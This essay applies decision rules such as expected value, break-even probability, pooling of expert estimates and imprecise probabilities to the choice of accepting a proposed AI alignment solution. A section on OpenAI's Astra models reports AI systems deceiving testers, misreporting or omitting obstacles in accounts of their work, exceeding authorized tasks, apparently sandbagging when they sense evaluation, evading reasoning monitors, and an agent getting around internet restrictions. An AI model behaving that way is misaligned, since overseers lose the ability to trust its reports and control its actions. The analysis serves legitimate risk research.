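# Maxmin, minimax regret and robust decision rules for accepting an alignment solution

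## Accepting or rejecting a proposed alignment solution

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. A *proposed alignment solution* is a method that its proponents claim would make a very powerful AI system do this reliably, even if nobody could easily stop or correct the system once it was running. A decision-maker, such as a company's board or a government, can *accept* the proposed solution, which means relying on it and deploying the system, or *reject* it, which means withholding the system and keeping the present situation.

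The proposed solution is either *sound* (it works) or *unsound* (it fails, and accepting it ends in catastrophe). The *catastrophe probability*, p, is the chance that accepting the solution ends in catastrophe. If there were an agreed value of p, a short calculation would settle the choice, but credible estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers several rules for choosing when the probabilities are in dispute, and they do not all give the same answer. Little published work applies these rules to this decision, so most of the relevant argument comes from economics and the philosophy of science.

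### Why testing does not settle the question

Testing is the obvious way to find out whether a proposed solution is sound, and developers already do a lot of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for its flagship model, describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran different tests and found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people then install) in simulation.

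Both results can be true. A score of zero is decent evidence about situations that resemble the test, but weaker evidence about situations that don't.

Econometricians call this an *identification problem*, a gap in what the data can reveal that does not shrink as the sample grows. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss it for surveys and medical trials, but the same structure applies to deployment decisions, which they do not address. One of their examples is the main US household survey of employment, which had a response rate of 67.1% in July 2025. Suppose that 60% of the households that responded would answer yes to some question. Those households make up about 40% of all households surveyed. The 33% that did not respond might all have answered yes or all have answered no, so the true share could be anywhere between 40%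 and 73%. Interviewing ten times as many households at the same response rate would not narrow that interval.

A powerful AI system's behaviour in tests is like the answers of the households that responded, and its behaviour after deployment, when it has real power and opportunities, is like the missing answers of those that did not. A developer who runs 3,000 independent tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate *under test conditions* is below about one in a thousand. To apply this figure to deployment, the developer must assume that the system will behave as it did in the tests. Survey researchers make a similar assumption when they treat data as "missing at random", and Dominitz and Manski complain that the profession widely does so whether or not the assumption is correct.

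AI systems may notice when they are being tested, which is a particular reason to doubt that missing data are missing at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, is quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI observed more signs of *evaluation awareness* in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, meaning behaviour that suggests the model has noticed it is being tested. It also found that the new model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written-out reasoning. According to thezvi, scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests fell slightly, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The blogger's best guess is that the model performed below its ability because it sensed an evaluation. If this is even possible, the missing data can't be assumed to be missing at random,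 and a clean test record is weaker evidence than its length suggests.

More of the same data will not close a gap like this. Dominitz and Manski allow two ways to narrow it, a different type of data or further assumptions. They also cite what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. For alignment, a different type of data might mean examining a system's internal workings instead of its behaviour. The data that would settle the matter come from deployment, and if the solution is unsound, we would get them as the catastrophe happens. Tests can still change p a lot, but they can't guarantee that two people with different assumptions about the gap will arrive at the same p.

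### Two errors, and why acceptance is an act

A decision-maker can have any degree of confidence in a proposed alignment solution but must either deploy the system or withhold it. They can coherently think the solution is probably sound and still refuse to deploy because the stakes are too high for "probably" to be enough. They can also coherently have serious doubts and deploy anyway because they think waiting is worse.

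Philosophers of science study the gap between evidence and acceptance under the name *inductive risk*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, cites Carl Hempel (1965) for the term and quotes Heather Douglas's 2000 definition of it as "the chance that one will be wrong in accepting (or rejecting) a scientific hypothesis." He also cites Richard Rudner (1953) and Douglas for the point that coherent planning under uncertainty needs values as well as knowledge. Nobody can say how much evidence is enough without some view of how bad an error would be, and the evidence bears only on how likely the error is.

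For a proposed alignment solution the two possible errors are:

- accepting an unsound solution, which ends in catastrophe;
- rejecting a sound one, which forgoes whatever good the system would have done and prolongs whatever dangers it would have ended.

For many problems, scientists can sensibly report the probability and let the decision-maker supply the values, so that the science itself can stay free of them. But this division of labour depends on the scientists having one credible probability to report, and here they disagree about what it is.

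The two errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. Accepting an unsound solution would be an unmistakable error, but rejecting a sound one would leave almost no evidence, because nobody would observe what acceptance would have done. Dominitz and Manski treat unobservable counterfactuals of this kind as a fundamental source of missing data in medicine and public policy. A long history of rejections would therefore not show whether the decision-makers had been wise or too cautious.

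Some fields deal with the two errors by convention. In clinical trials, according to Manski, researchers usually start from the hypothesis that an innovation and the status quo treatment do equally well on average. If the data do not reject that hypothesis, they recommend keeping the status quo. This convention places the burden of proof on the innovation before anyone has asked how much patients would lose from each kind of mistake. "Withhold the system until its developers prove it safe" has the same form. It may well be the right policy for powerful AI, but it needs an argument about the size of the losses.

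### A rejection in practice: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI made a decision of roughly this kind, with smaller stakes. On 28 September it said that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to offer in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, from October. Rai (2026) gives the reasons in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's report. In internal tests the model showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour than its predecessor had, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

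Jain also said that for anything to do with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls model laziness, the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets hard. According to Mint, the company had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. The rejection left OpenAI's customers without a more persistent model for a while.

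It was not a long while. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable systems when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. As Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts, it resumed training not long before the November release, after cutting off the models' internet access. (Mint's account ties the pause to an agent in a training run that got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI said that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.)

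The second decision is more instructive. In the system card, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. How a model reports on its work was one of the two grounds for shelving GPT-6.1. Both comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show whether the new model improved on the shelved one. OpenAI also says that it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Still, thezvi interprets similar scores as a decline, because in thezvi's view evaluations become more misleading as models advance, while OpenAI evidently considered the scores good enough.

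None of the reported reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra refers to catastrophe, let alone to its probability. The decision was based on whether the model's behaviour in tests met a standard. The case was also easier to decide because the tests went badly, and a failed test provides a counterexample, whereas passing only means that the test didn't find one. A proposed alignment solution is harder to judge when it passes every test and experts still disagree about p.

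### The payoff table and the break-even probability

Choosing between two possible errors requires knowing how much harm each would do, not just that both could happen. In Manski's medical example, a doctor deciding whether to watch a patient at risk or treat aggressively needs to know how large the harms of the illness and of the side effects are. For an alignment solution, let B be the gain from accepting a sound one and L the loss from accepting an unsound one, both measured relative to rejecting, which counts as zero.

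| | Solution is sound (probability 1 − p) | Solution is unsound (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | +B | −L |
| **Reject** | 0 | 0 |

Neither act is better in both columns, which in decision theory means that neither *dominates* the other. If one did, that would settle the choice, since Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers that a chooser should discard a dominated act. They say there are reasonable methods for choosing among the remaining acts, but no single optimal one.

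The most familiar method is to compare *expected values*, weighting each outcome by its probability. For accepting this gives

(1 − p) × B − p × L

and for rejecting it gives 0. The *break-even probability*, p\*, is the value of p at which the two are equal:

(1 − p\*) × B = p\* × L

Multiplying out the left side gives B − p\*B = p\*L. Moving the p\* terms together gives B = p\* × (B + L), and so

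p\* = B / (B + L).

Accepting has the higher expected value when p is below p\*, and rejecting does when p is above it. The threshold p\* depends only on the ratio of L to B. A decision-maker who believes that p is 0.01 and accepts on grounds of expected value is therefore implicitly treating the catastrophe as at most 99 times as bad as the success would be good.

The bottom row is zero because value is measured from the present situation and rejection is assumed to be worth the same in both columns. The first choice is harmless, since any reference point would do. The second is a real simplification, since a rival might, for instance, deploy the same unsound method a year later. The formula still holds without that assumption if B and L stand for the *differences* between accepting and rejecting in each column. A disadvantage of waiting then favours accepting, because it raises B and lowers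 L by the same amount, which raises p\*.

### The running example

Let rejecting be worth 0, accepting a sound solution +1 and accepting an unsound one −10. Then

p\* = 1 / (1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 0.091,

and the expected value of accepting simplifies to 1 − 11p. On these numbers, 90% confidence that the solution is sound is not quite enough. At p = 0.1 accepting has an expected value of −0.1, so a decision-maker can think success nine times as likely as failure and still do better to wait.

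Now let the experts dispute p, with the lowest credible estimate at 0.001 and the highest at 0.5. At the low end the expected value of accepting is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10 = +0.989,

which is nearly the whole gain from a sound solution. At the high end it is

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5.

The same rule applied to the same payoffs says accept to one expert and reject to the other, and neither finds the matter close.

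These payoffs are illustrative and are not based on any published estimate. Many people would put the loss far above ten times the gain, especially if the catastrophe is human extinction. With L at 100, the break-even probability p\* drops to about 0.0099, which is still well inside the disputed range, and it stays inside for any loss between 1 and 999 times the gain. The disagreement in the example matters because the estimates lie on both sides of p\*, not because they are far apart. If the loss is ten times the gain and the estimates range from 0.001 to 0.05, they differ by a factor of fifty, but accepting has the higher expected value under all of them.

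### Risk and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the probabilities are known, as they are for a roulette wheel and nearly are for an insurer with a long record of house fires. They speak of *deep uncertainty* when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes. The choice about a proposed alignment solution is made under deep uncertainty. Nobody has a record of past deployments of very powerful systems from which to estimate probabilities, and experts disagree about how such systems would behave as well as about the odds.

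Averaging the estimates turns deep uncertainty back into risk, but the decision can then depend on which of two reasonable averages is used, without any new information about AI. In the example, the ordinary average of 0.001 and 0.5 is 0.2505, well above p\*, which means rejecting the solution. The geometric mean, a common choice when estimates differ by large factors, is about 0.022, which means accepting it.

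Manski would distrust either number. He uses the term *incredible certitude* for exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them, and one variety he lists, "dueling certitudes", fits two experts who each announce a single p. Dominitz and Manski extend the criticism to statisticians who place a subjective probability distribution on the possible assumptions when there is little credible basis for choosing one. Defenders of expected value reply that a decision-maker has to do something, and that acting on a considered guess is better than pretending to have none. Manski proposes keeping every possibility that the evidence leaves open and choosing a policy without first accepting any one theory. In the running example, this means finding a decision rule that takes the whole *probability range* from 0.001 to 0.5 as its input. Such rules include maxmin expected utility, which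 ranks options by their lowest expected value in the range, and minimax regret, which has long been associated with Manski's work.

A *stable verdict* is one that does not change when a disputed input moves within its disputed range. A rule can easily give one by ignoring p, as "always reject" and "always accept" do. But always rejecting forgoes an expected gain of 0.989 if the low estimate is right, and always accepting takes on an expected loss of 4.5 if the high estimate is right. Each rule should therefore be judged on whether its verdict stays the same across the disputed range of p, and on how much the decision-maker gives up, on each side's estimate, to get that stability.

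## How far published estimates of the danger and of the cost of waiting disagree

The running example's range for p, from 0.001 to 0.5, is illustrative, but published estimates of the danger from AI vary at least as widely. The break-even probability p\* also varies, from far below 1% to 97%, across the valuations of success and catastrophe that people seriously defend.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

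AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies in December 2024 and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The group asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Three versions of the question together drew 1,489 answers, with 51% of researchers giving a probability of at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

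The averages hide most of the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that individual researchers' answers to this question, in one of the largest surveys of the field, ran from 0% to 100%. (The same paper put the question to 241 language models, with the result in its title. Developers train these models on what people write, so this is hardly an independent opinion.)

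The 2023 median is below the running example's p\* of 0.091, and the 2024 median is just above it. A decision-maker who used the median as p would have switched from accepting to rejecting between the two rounds, although nobody had examined a proposed solution in the meantime.

Small changes in wording seem to have only a limited effect on the median estimate. AI Impacts assigns versions of the question to respondents at random, and its *FAQ* reports that all three versions had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart's report on the 2023 round found somewhat more variation in the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question. Larger changes in wording can matter a great deal. In the latest round, researchers put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply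 than people by 2042, but when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

Non-response is a bigger problem, one that Dominitz and Manski describe for household surveys. The 1,489 answers are 7.5% of the addresses that AI Impacts emailed. Without any assumption about those who didn't answer, the share of all the researchers emailed who would give at least 10% could be anywhere from about 4% to about 96%. Nobody believes the extremes, but there are reasons to suspect bias in both directions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round and thought that many of the questions took an existential threat for granted.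 But AI Impacts thinks that its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

Some of those researchers have given very high figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without a time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three estimates differ in their time horizons and conditions, and the people who volunteer such numbers are not a random sample. Irving gave his in a series of interviews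 by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which admits that its interviewees are unrepresentative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave at least 10% in the same series, called his own figure absurdly high.

The lowest figures tend to come from people who specialise in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2023. The median estimate among AI specialists was a chance of about 3% that AI causes human extinction this century, a figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, was about 0.4%.

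The institute then brought together 22 people from the two camps to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' estimate of about 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would narrow the gap. They expected one of the best of these to close only about a twentieth of it. If they are right, a few more years of evidence will not settle the dispute for a decision-maker. Forecasts of the pace of AI progress also differ widely. The median expert on the institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories do, according to Portfolio.

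Some panels use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be over five years. IDM reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and that five stayed above 10% even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. But any loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a severe hurricane can cost that much. Such an event would have a far smaller L in the payoff table than extinction does, so these figures don't belong in the same probability range as estimates for extinction.

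### From AI in general to one proposed solution

These numbers cover AI in general, whoever builds it and whatever safety method they use, so none of them is p, which concerns one particular solution that people have examined.

An overall estimate of 10% is compatible with very different values of p. Suppose one researcher with that estimate thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone ever deploys a system powerful enough to cause the catastrophe, and that only the first deployment could cause it. Her risk given deployment is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. Another researcher is sure that there will be ten such deployments and gives each an independent 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, so his overall estimate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Their survey answers would be almost identical, but if each applied their per-deployment figure to the running example, she would reject the solution and he would accept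 it.

A solution that has survived determined attempts to break it ought to be safer than what an average developer would deploy, which pulls p below the survey figures. But those figures also include futures in which cautious people refuse to deploy, and excluding those futures, as p does by definition, pushes it up. Part of the overall risk would remain after a rejection, since somebody else might deploy, and that part counts against rejecting.

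So these surveys don't determine the endpoints of a probability range, and which estimates to include is a separate question. The surveys do show that informed people's estimates of a closely related risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Only unusually good evidence about a particular solution would resolve that disagreement.

### Bostrom's 97%

Even if everybody agreed on p, they could still disagree about whether to accept, because they might value the outcomes differently. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) contains the most striking calculation in favour of accepting. It counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view.

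In his simplest model the choice is between launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

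(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. In terms of the payoff table, B is 1,360 years and L is only 40, so p\* = 1,360 / 1,400, or 0.971. The catastrophe costs so little because, on this way of counting, everyone alive was going to die within a few decades anyway.

Bostrom also gives a general version. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Then launching is better for existing people if

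x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, with no change in quality, the threshold would drop to 33%. Discounting the future also lowers it. A discount rate of 3% a year, the medium rate in his later models, amounts to adding 0.03 to both death rates. The threshold is then about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years, because most of those years are too distant to count for much.

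The alternative to launching matters even more. The p\* of 97% comes from comparing "now" with "never", but a decision-maker who rejects one proposed solution may get a better one later. If waiting one year were certain to produce a sound solution, and all of Bostrom's numbers stayed the same, each person would have about a 2.5% chance of dying during the wait, and p\* would fall to about 2.4%. If the sound solution took ten years, p\* would be about 21%. No real delay guarantees a sound solution, and in Bostrom's own timing models safety improves only gradually. In those models, the best policy is often to move quickly until the system is ready and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

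The paper drew a lot of criticism online. Many commenters rejected the person-affecting view, since most people care what happens to their children and to humanity after they die. Others complained that the model leaves out slower routes to long life, such as ordinary medical research, as well as outcomes worse than death.

One commenter pointed out that a model that adds up expected years of life is indifferent between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a policy of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second option monstrous. The first is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

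Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, on its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%. It was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and he offers the later models because this one leaves out so much. He does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thinks it is worth working out because it may be one component of a more plausible view. He also answered that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to proceed, even if the expected consequences were the same.

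This seems a fair defence of the simple model, but the commenter's comparison applies to the later models too. The commenter re-coded Bostrom's first timing model with an initial risk of 50%, falling by 5% a year. Life expectancy was highest if launch came when the remaining risk was still 32%.

### Jones's model: how much is more consumption worth?

If the main benefit of AI is wealth instead of longer life, the tolerable risk depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. Bostrom summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best running time is highly sensitive to that rate of decline.

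A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year adds a tenth of a year's consumption to every later year of life but carries a 1% chance of losing all those years. The planner should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%).

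If an extra dollar loses half its value each time consumption doubles (logarithmic utility), it takes 40 years to get from six to ten, with a total extinction risk of about 33%. If an extra dollar instead loses three-quarters of its value with each doubling, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. The growth rate and the yearly danger are the same in both cases. The only difference is how quickly extra consumption loses value, and economists do not agree on that.

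Bostrom adds that the planner will tolerate far more cumulative risk if the AI also reduces mortality. This makes sense, since extra consumption loses its value to people much faster than extra years of life do.

### Häggström on risking everything

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing you and your family. You refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company deciding whether to release a powerful model has even more reason for restraint than the driver, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, billions of lives are at stake instead of four, and the company hasn't asked the people it is putting at risk. He grants that the benefits are also vastly greater than five minutes, but regards the possible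 loss as larger still by many orders of magnitude.

Häggström uses the term *Faust parameter*, borrowed from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for the highest extinction probability that a person would accept for the sake of AI's benefits. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, arguing that other things threaten humanity too and that AI might save us from them. Under expected value, a p\* of 2% treats the catastrophe as 49 times as bad as success is good. Häggström gives no figure for himself, but says his is well below the current risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He puts the burden of proof on the developers.

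He also warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Häggström considers whether a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be low enough to accept. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single technical product. He doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to notorious paradoxes. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of launching. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If a sound superintelligence could prevent those deaths, launching it a little over an hour sooner would save 8,000 lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction looks outrageous for an ordinary product, but someone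 who shares Bostrom's hopes for superintelligence and counts only existing people would consider the risk well worth taking.

### Counting every future generation

Taking a small risk of extinction to avoid waiting is no longer worthwhile if future people count as much as people alive today. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million risk of preventing all those lives amounts to an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the world's present population. Häggström considers this argument unnecessary, since an AI that might kill everyone now alive is reason enough to act, but many philosophers take it seriously.

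Suppose that humanity has a million good years ahead of it if all goes well, and that rejecting a proposed solution postpones them by one year. Accepting a sound solution gains that one year, and accepting an unsound one loses the other 999,999. So

p\* = 1 / (1 + 999,999), or one in a million.

The exact number depends on the arbitrary choice of a million years, but the conclusion mostly does not. Even if rejection meant losing 900 years, p\* would be only 0.0009. Bostrom used the same reasoning in 2003 to conclude that, from this point of view, very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

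This assumes that rejecting the solution only postpones the good future. If rejection lost that future forever, or carried serious dangers of its own, B would also be enormous and p\* could be almost anything.

### Three thresholds

Bostrom's valuation, the running example and the long future give three values of p\* to set against the disputed range of p:

| What counts | L divided by B | p\* | Higher expected value if p = 0.001 | Higher expected value if p = 0.5 |
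|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for existing people, launching now or never | 0.03 | 0.97 | Accept | Accept |
| The running example | 10 | 0.091 | Accept | Reject |
| All future generations, with a one-year delay | 999,999 | 0.000001 | Reject | Reject |

In the first row even the most pessimistic expert favours accepting, and in the last row even the most optimistic favours rejecting. In both rows, any rule that compares expected values across the range gives the answer the experts share, even though they disagree about p. A rule that ignores probabilities, such as outcome maximin, can give a different answer, and in the first row it does. The middle row is the only one where p\* falls between the lowest and highest estimates, so it is the only one where the answer depends on how a rule handles the disagreement.

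## Expected utility with a range of probabilities

The orthodox approach to a disputed probability is to choose a single number anyway and use it to maximize expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the chooser. The running example's payoffs of +1 and −10 are utilities, so expected utility here is the same as expected value. According to Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018), orthodox decision theory assumes that a chooser's beliefs and preferences are rich enough to fix one probability for every state of the world. John Broome, a philosopher who has written on climate policy, grants that the evidence often doesn't fix one. His advice, quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2020), is to form a best guess anyway and "do your best with probabilities and values".

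### Merging the estimates into one number

A board whose two experts put p at 0.001 and 0.5 needs a way to combine these into a single best guess. One way is to take the plain average, called *linear pooling*, which gives 0.2505. At that probability, accepting has an expected value of −1.76, so the board rejects.

*Log-odds pooling* averages the logarithms of the odds, p / (1 − p), instead of averaging the probabilities. A probability of 0.001 is odds of 1 to 999, and a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. Averaging their logarithms gives the geometric mean of the odds, which is 1 to √999, or about 1 to 31.6. This is a probability of 1/32.6, or about 0.031. At that probability, accepting has an expected value of +0.66, so the board accepts.

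(The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, 0.022, has a defect. The same average for the chance that the solution is *sound* is 0.707, and the two don't add up to 1. Working with odds repairs this.)

The two methods react very differently when one of the experts becomes more extreme:

| Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.2505 (reject) | 0.031 (accept) |
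| 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.25 (reject) | 0.001 (accept) |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.4505 (reject) | 0.087 (accept) |

With two experts, the plain average can never fall below half the higher estimate. It takes five experts at 0.001 to outvote one at 0.5. Log-odds pooling gives far more weight to confident optimists, so one expert at 0.001 almost exactly balances two at 0.5. If any expert puts p at exactly zero, the log-odds pool is also zero, unless another expert is certain of catastrophe, which makes the formula undefined. Surveys about AI in general include both respondents who answer zero and respondents who are certain of catastrophe.

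The better method depends on what you think the experts are doing. The plain average is right if one of them has the correct probability and the board has no idea which. The board then faces equal chances of an expected value of +0.989 and one of −4.5, which average −1.76. The average is negative because the loss the pessimist expects is much larger than the gain the optimist expects.

The statistician Leonard Savage argued, and Mogensen and Thorstad agree, that anyone who assigns probabilities to rival probability estimates is committed to their weighted average. The coin toss is a special case of this argument. In the running example, a board that gives the pessimist more than about an 18% chance of being right should reject the solution.

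Log-odds pooling suits cases where both experts look at the same evidence and each misreads it by some factor, in either direction. The pooled odds are 31.6 times the optimist's odds, and the pessimist's odds are 31.6 times the pooled odds, so the method treats the two as equally wrong. Neither average is right if the experts have separate evidence. If both started from even odds, the expert who is still at 0.5 has learned nothing that favours either outcome, and the board should adopt the other's 0.001.

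For a proposed alignment solution, the coin-toss story seems closer to the truth. A gap between 0.001 and 0.5 looks like a dispute between rival theories of how powerful AI systems behave. Estimates from the concerned and sceptical forecasters convened by the Forecasting Research Institute still differed by a factor of more than 150 after weeks of discussing the same evidence. If one of two theories is roughly right, there is little reason to use a number halfway between their estimates. But reasonable people can differ on this judgement about the experts, and it determines the verdict in the running example.

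With plain averaging, the decision can also depend on whether the board averages the experts' estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the solution passes a test that a sound solution is four times as likely to pass as an unsound one. If the board averages first and then updates, p falls from 0.2505 to about 0.077, and the board accepts. If each expert updates first, the estimates fall to 0.00025 and 0.2, their average is just over 0.1, and the board rejects. A board that took the coin-toss story literally would average first, because a pass is also some evidence that the optimist was right. Log-odds pooling gives about 0.008 in either order.

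Broome could answer that a board should think hard about its experts, pick a method and act on the result. But Mogensen and Thorstad trace much of the work on deep uncertainty to the worry that the best policy under a best guess may be disastrous, in expectation, under other probabilities that the evidence leaves open. A board that pools the log-odds and accepts the solution calculates an expected gain of 0.66, but the pessimist's estimate implies an expected loss of 4.5. Once the board has merged the estimates, its calculation no longer shows that risk.

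### Keeping the whole range

The alternative is to keep the range without putting weights on it. Philosophers call this having *imprecise credences*, degrees of belief that a set of probabilities represents better than a single number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise credences but gives an example of why somebody might have them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing in the evidence favours 54% over 18% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more computing power wouldn't help. An interval such as 10% to 80% seems a better fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a state of belief to a committee whose members each hold one precise probability.

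A committee whose members assign different probabilities needs a rule for deciding which acts are permissible. Isaac Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an act if it maximizes expected value under at least one probability in the set. Peter Walley's rule, *maximality*, permits an act unless some single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

In the running example, accepting beats rejecting at p = 0.001 and loses to it at p = 0.5, so each act is best somewhere in the range and E-admissibility permits both. Maximality permits both as well, since neither act is better throughout. This is no coincidence. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, notes that the two rules always agree when there are only two options. For a probability range from a to b:

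- if b is below p\*, both rules require accepting;
- if a is above p\*, both require rejecting;
- if p\* lies between a and b, both permit either.

E-admissibility and maximality can give different results once there is a third option. Suppose the board could release the system to a limited set of customers, which halves the gain from a sound solution to 0.5 but only reduces the loss from an unsound one to 6. Full acceptance beats this limited release whenever p is below about 0.11, and rejection beats it whenever p is above about 0.077. At least one of them is therefore better at every value of p, so E-admissibility rules out the limited release. Maximality permits it because no single alternative beats it across the whole range.

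Here E-admissibility looks like the better rule. If the board tossed a coin to choose between full acceptance and rejection, it would expect a gain of 0.5 if the solution is sound and a loss of 5 if it isn't. That is never worse than the limited release and sometimes better. Troffaes makes the same argument with bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximality permits a bet with a guaranteed payoff of 2.35, even though choosing randomly between two other bets, in the right proportions, has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

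Under both rules, narrowing the range can remove acts from the permitted list but never add any, which is a sensible response to learning. But neither rule requires the board to accept until the top of the range drops from 0.5 to below 0.091, or to reject until the bottom rises about ninetyfold.

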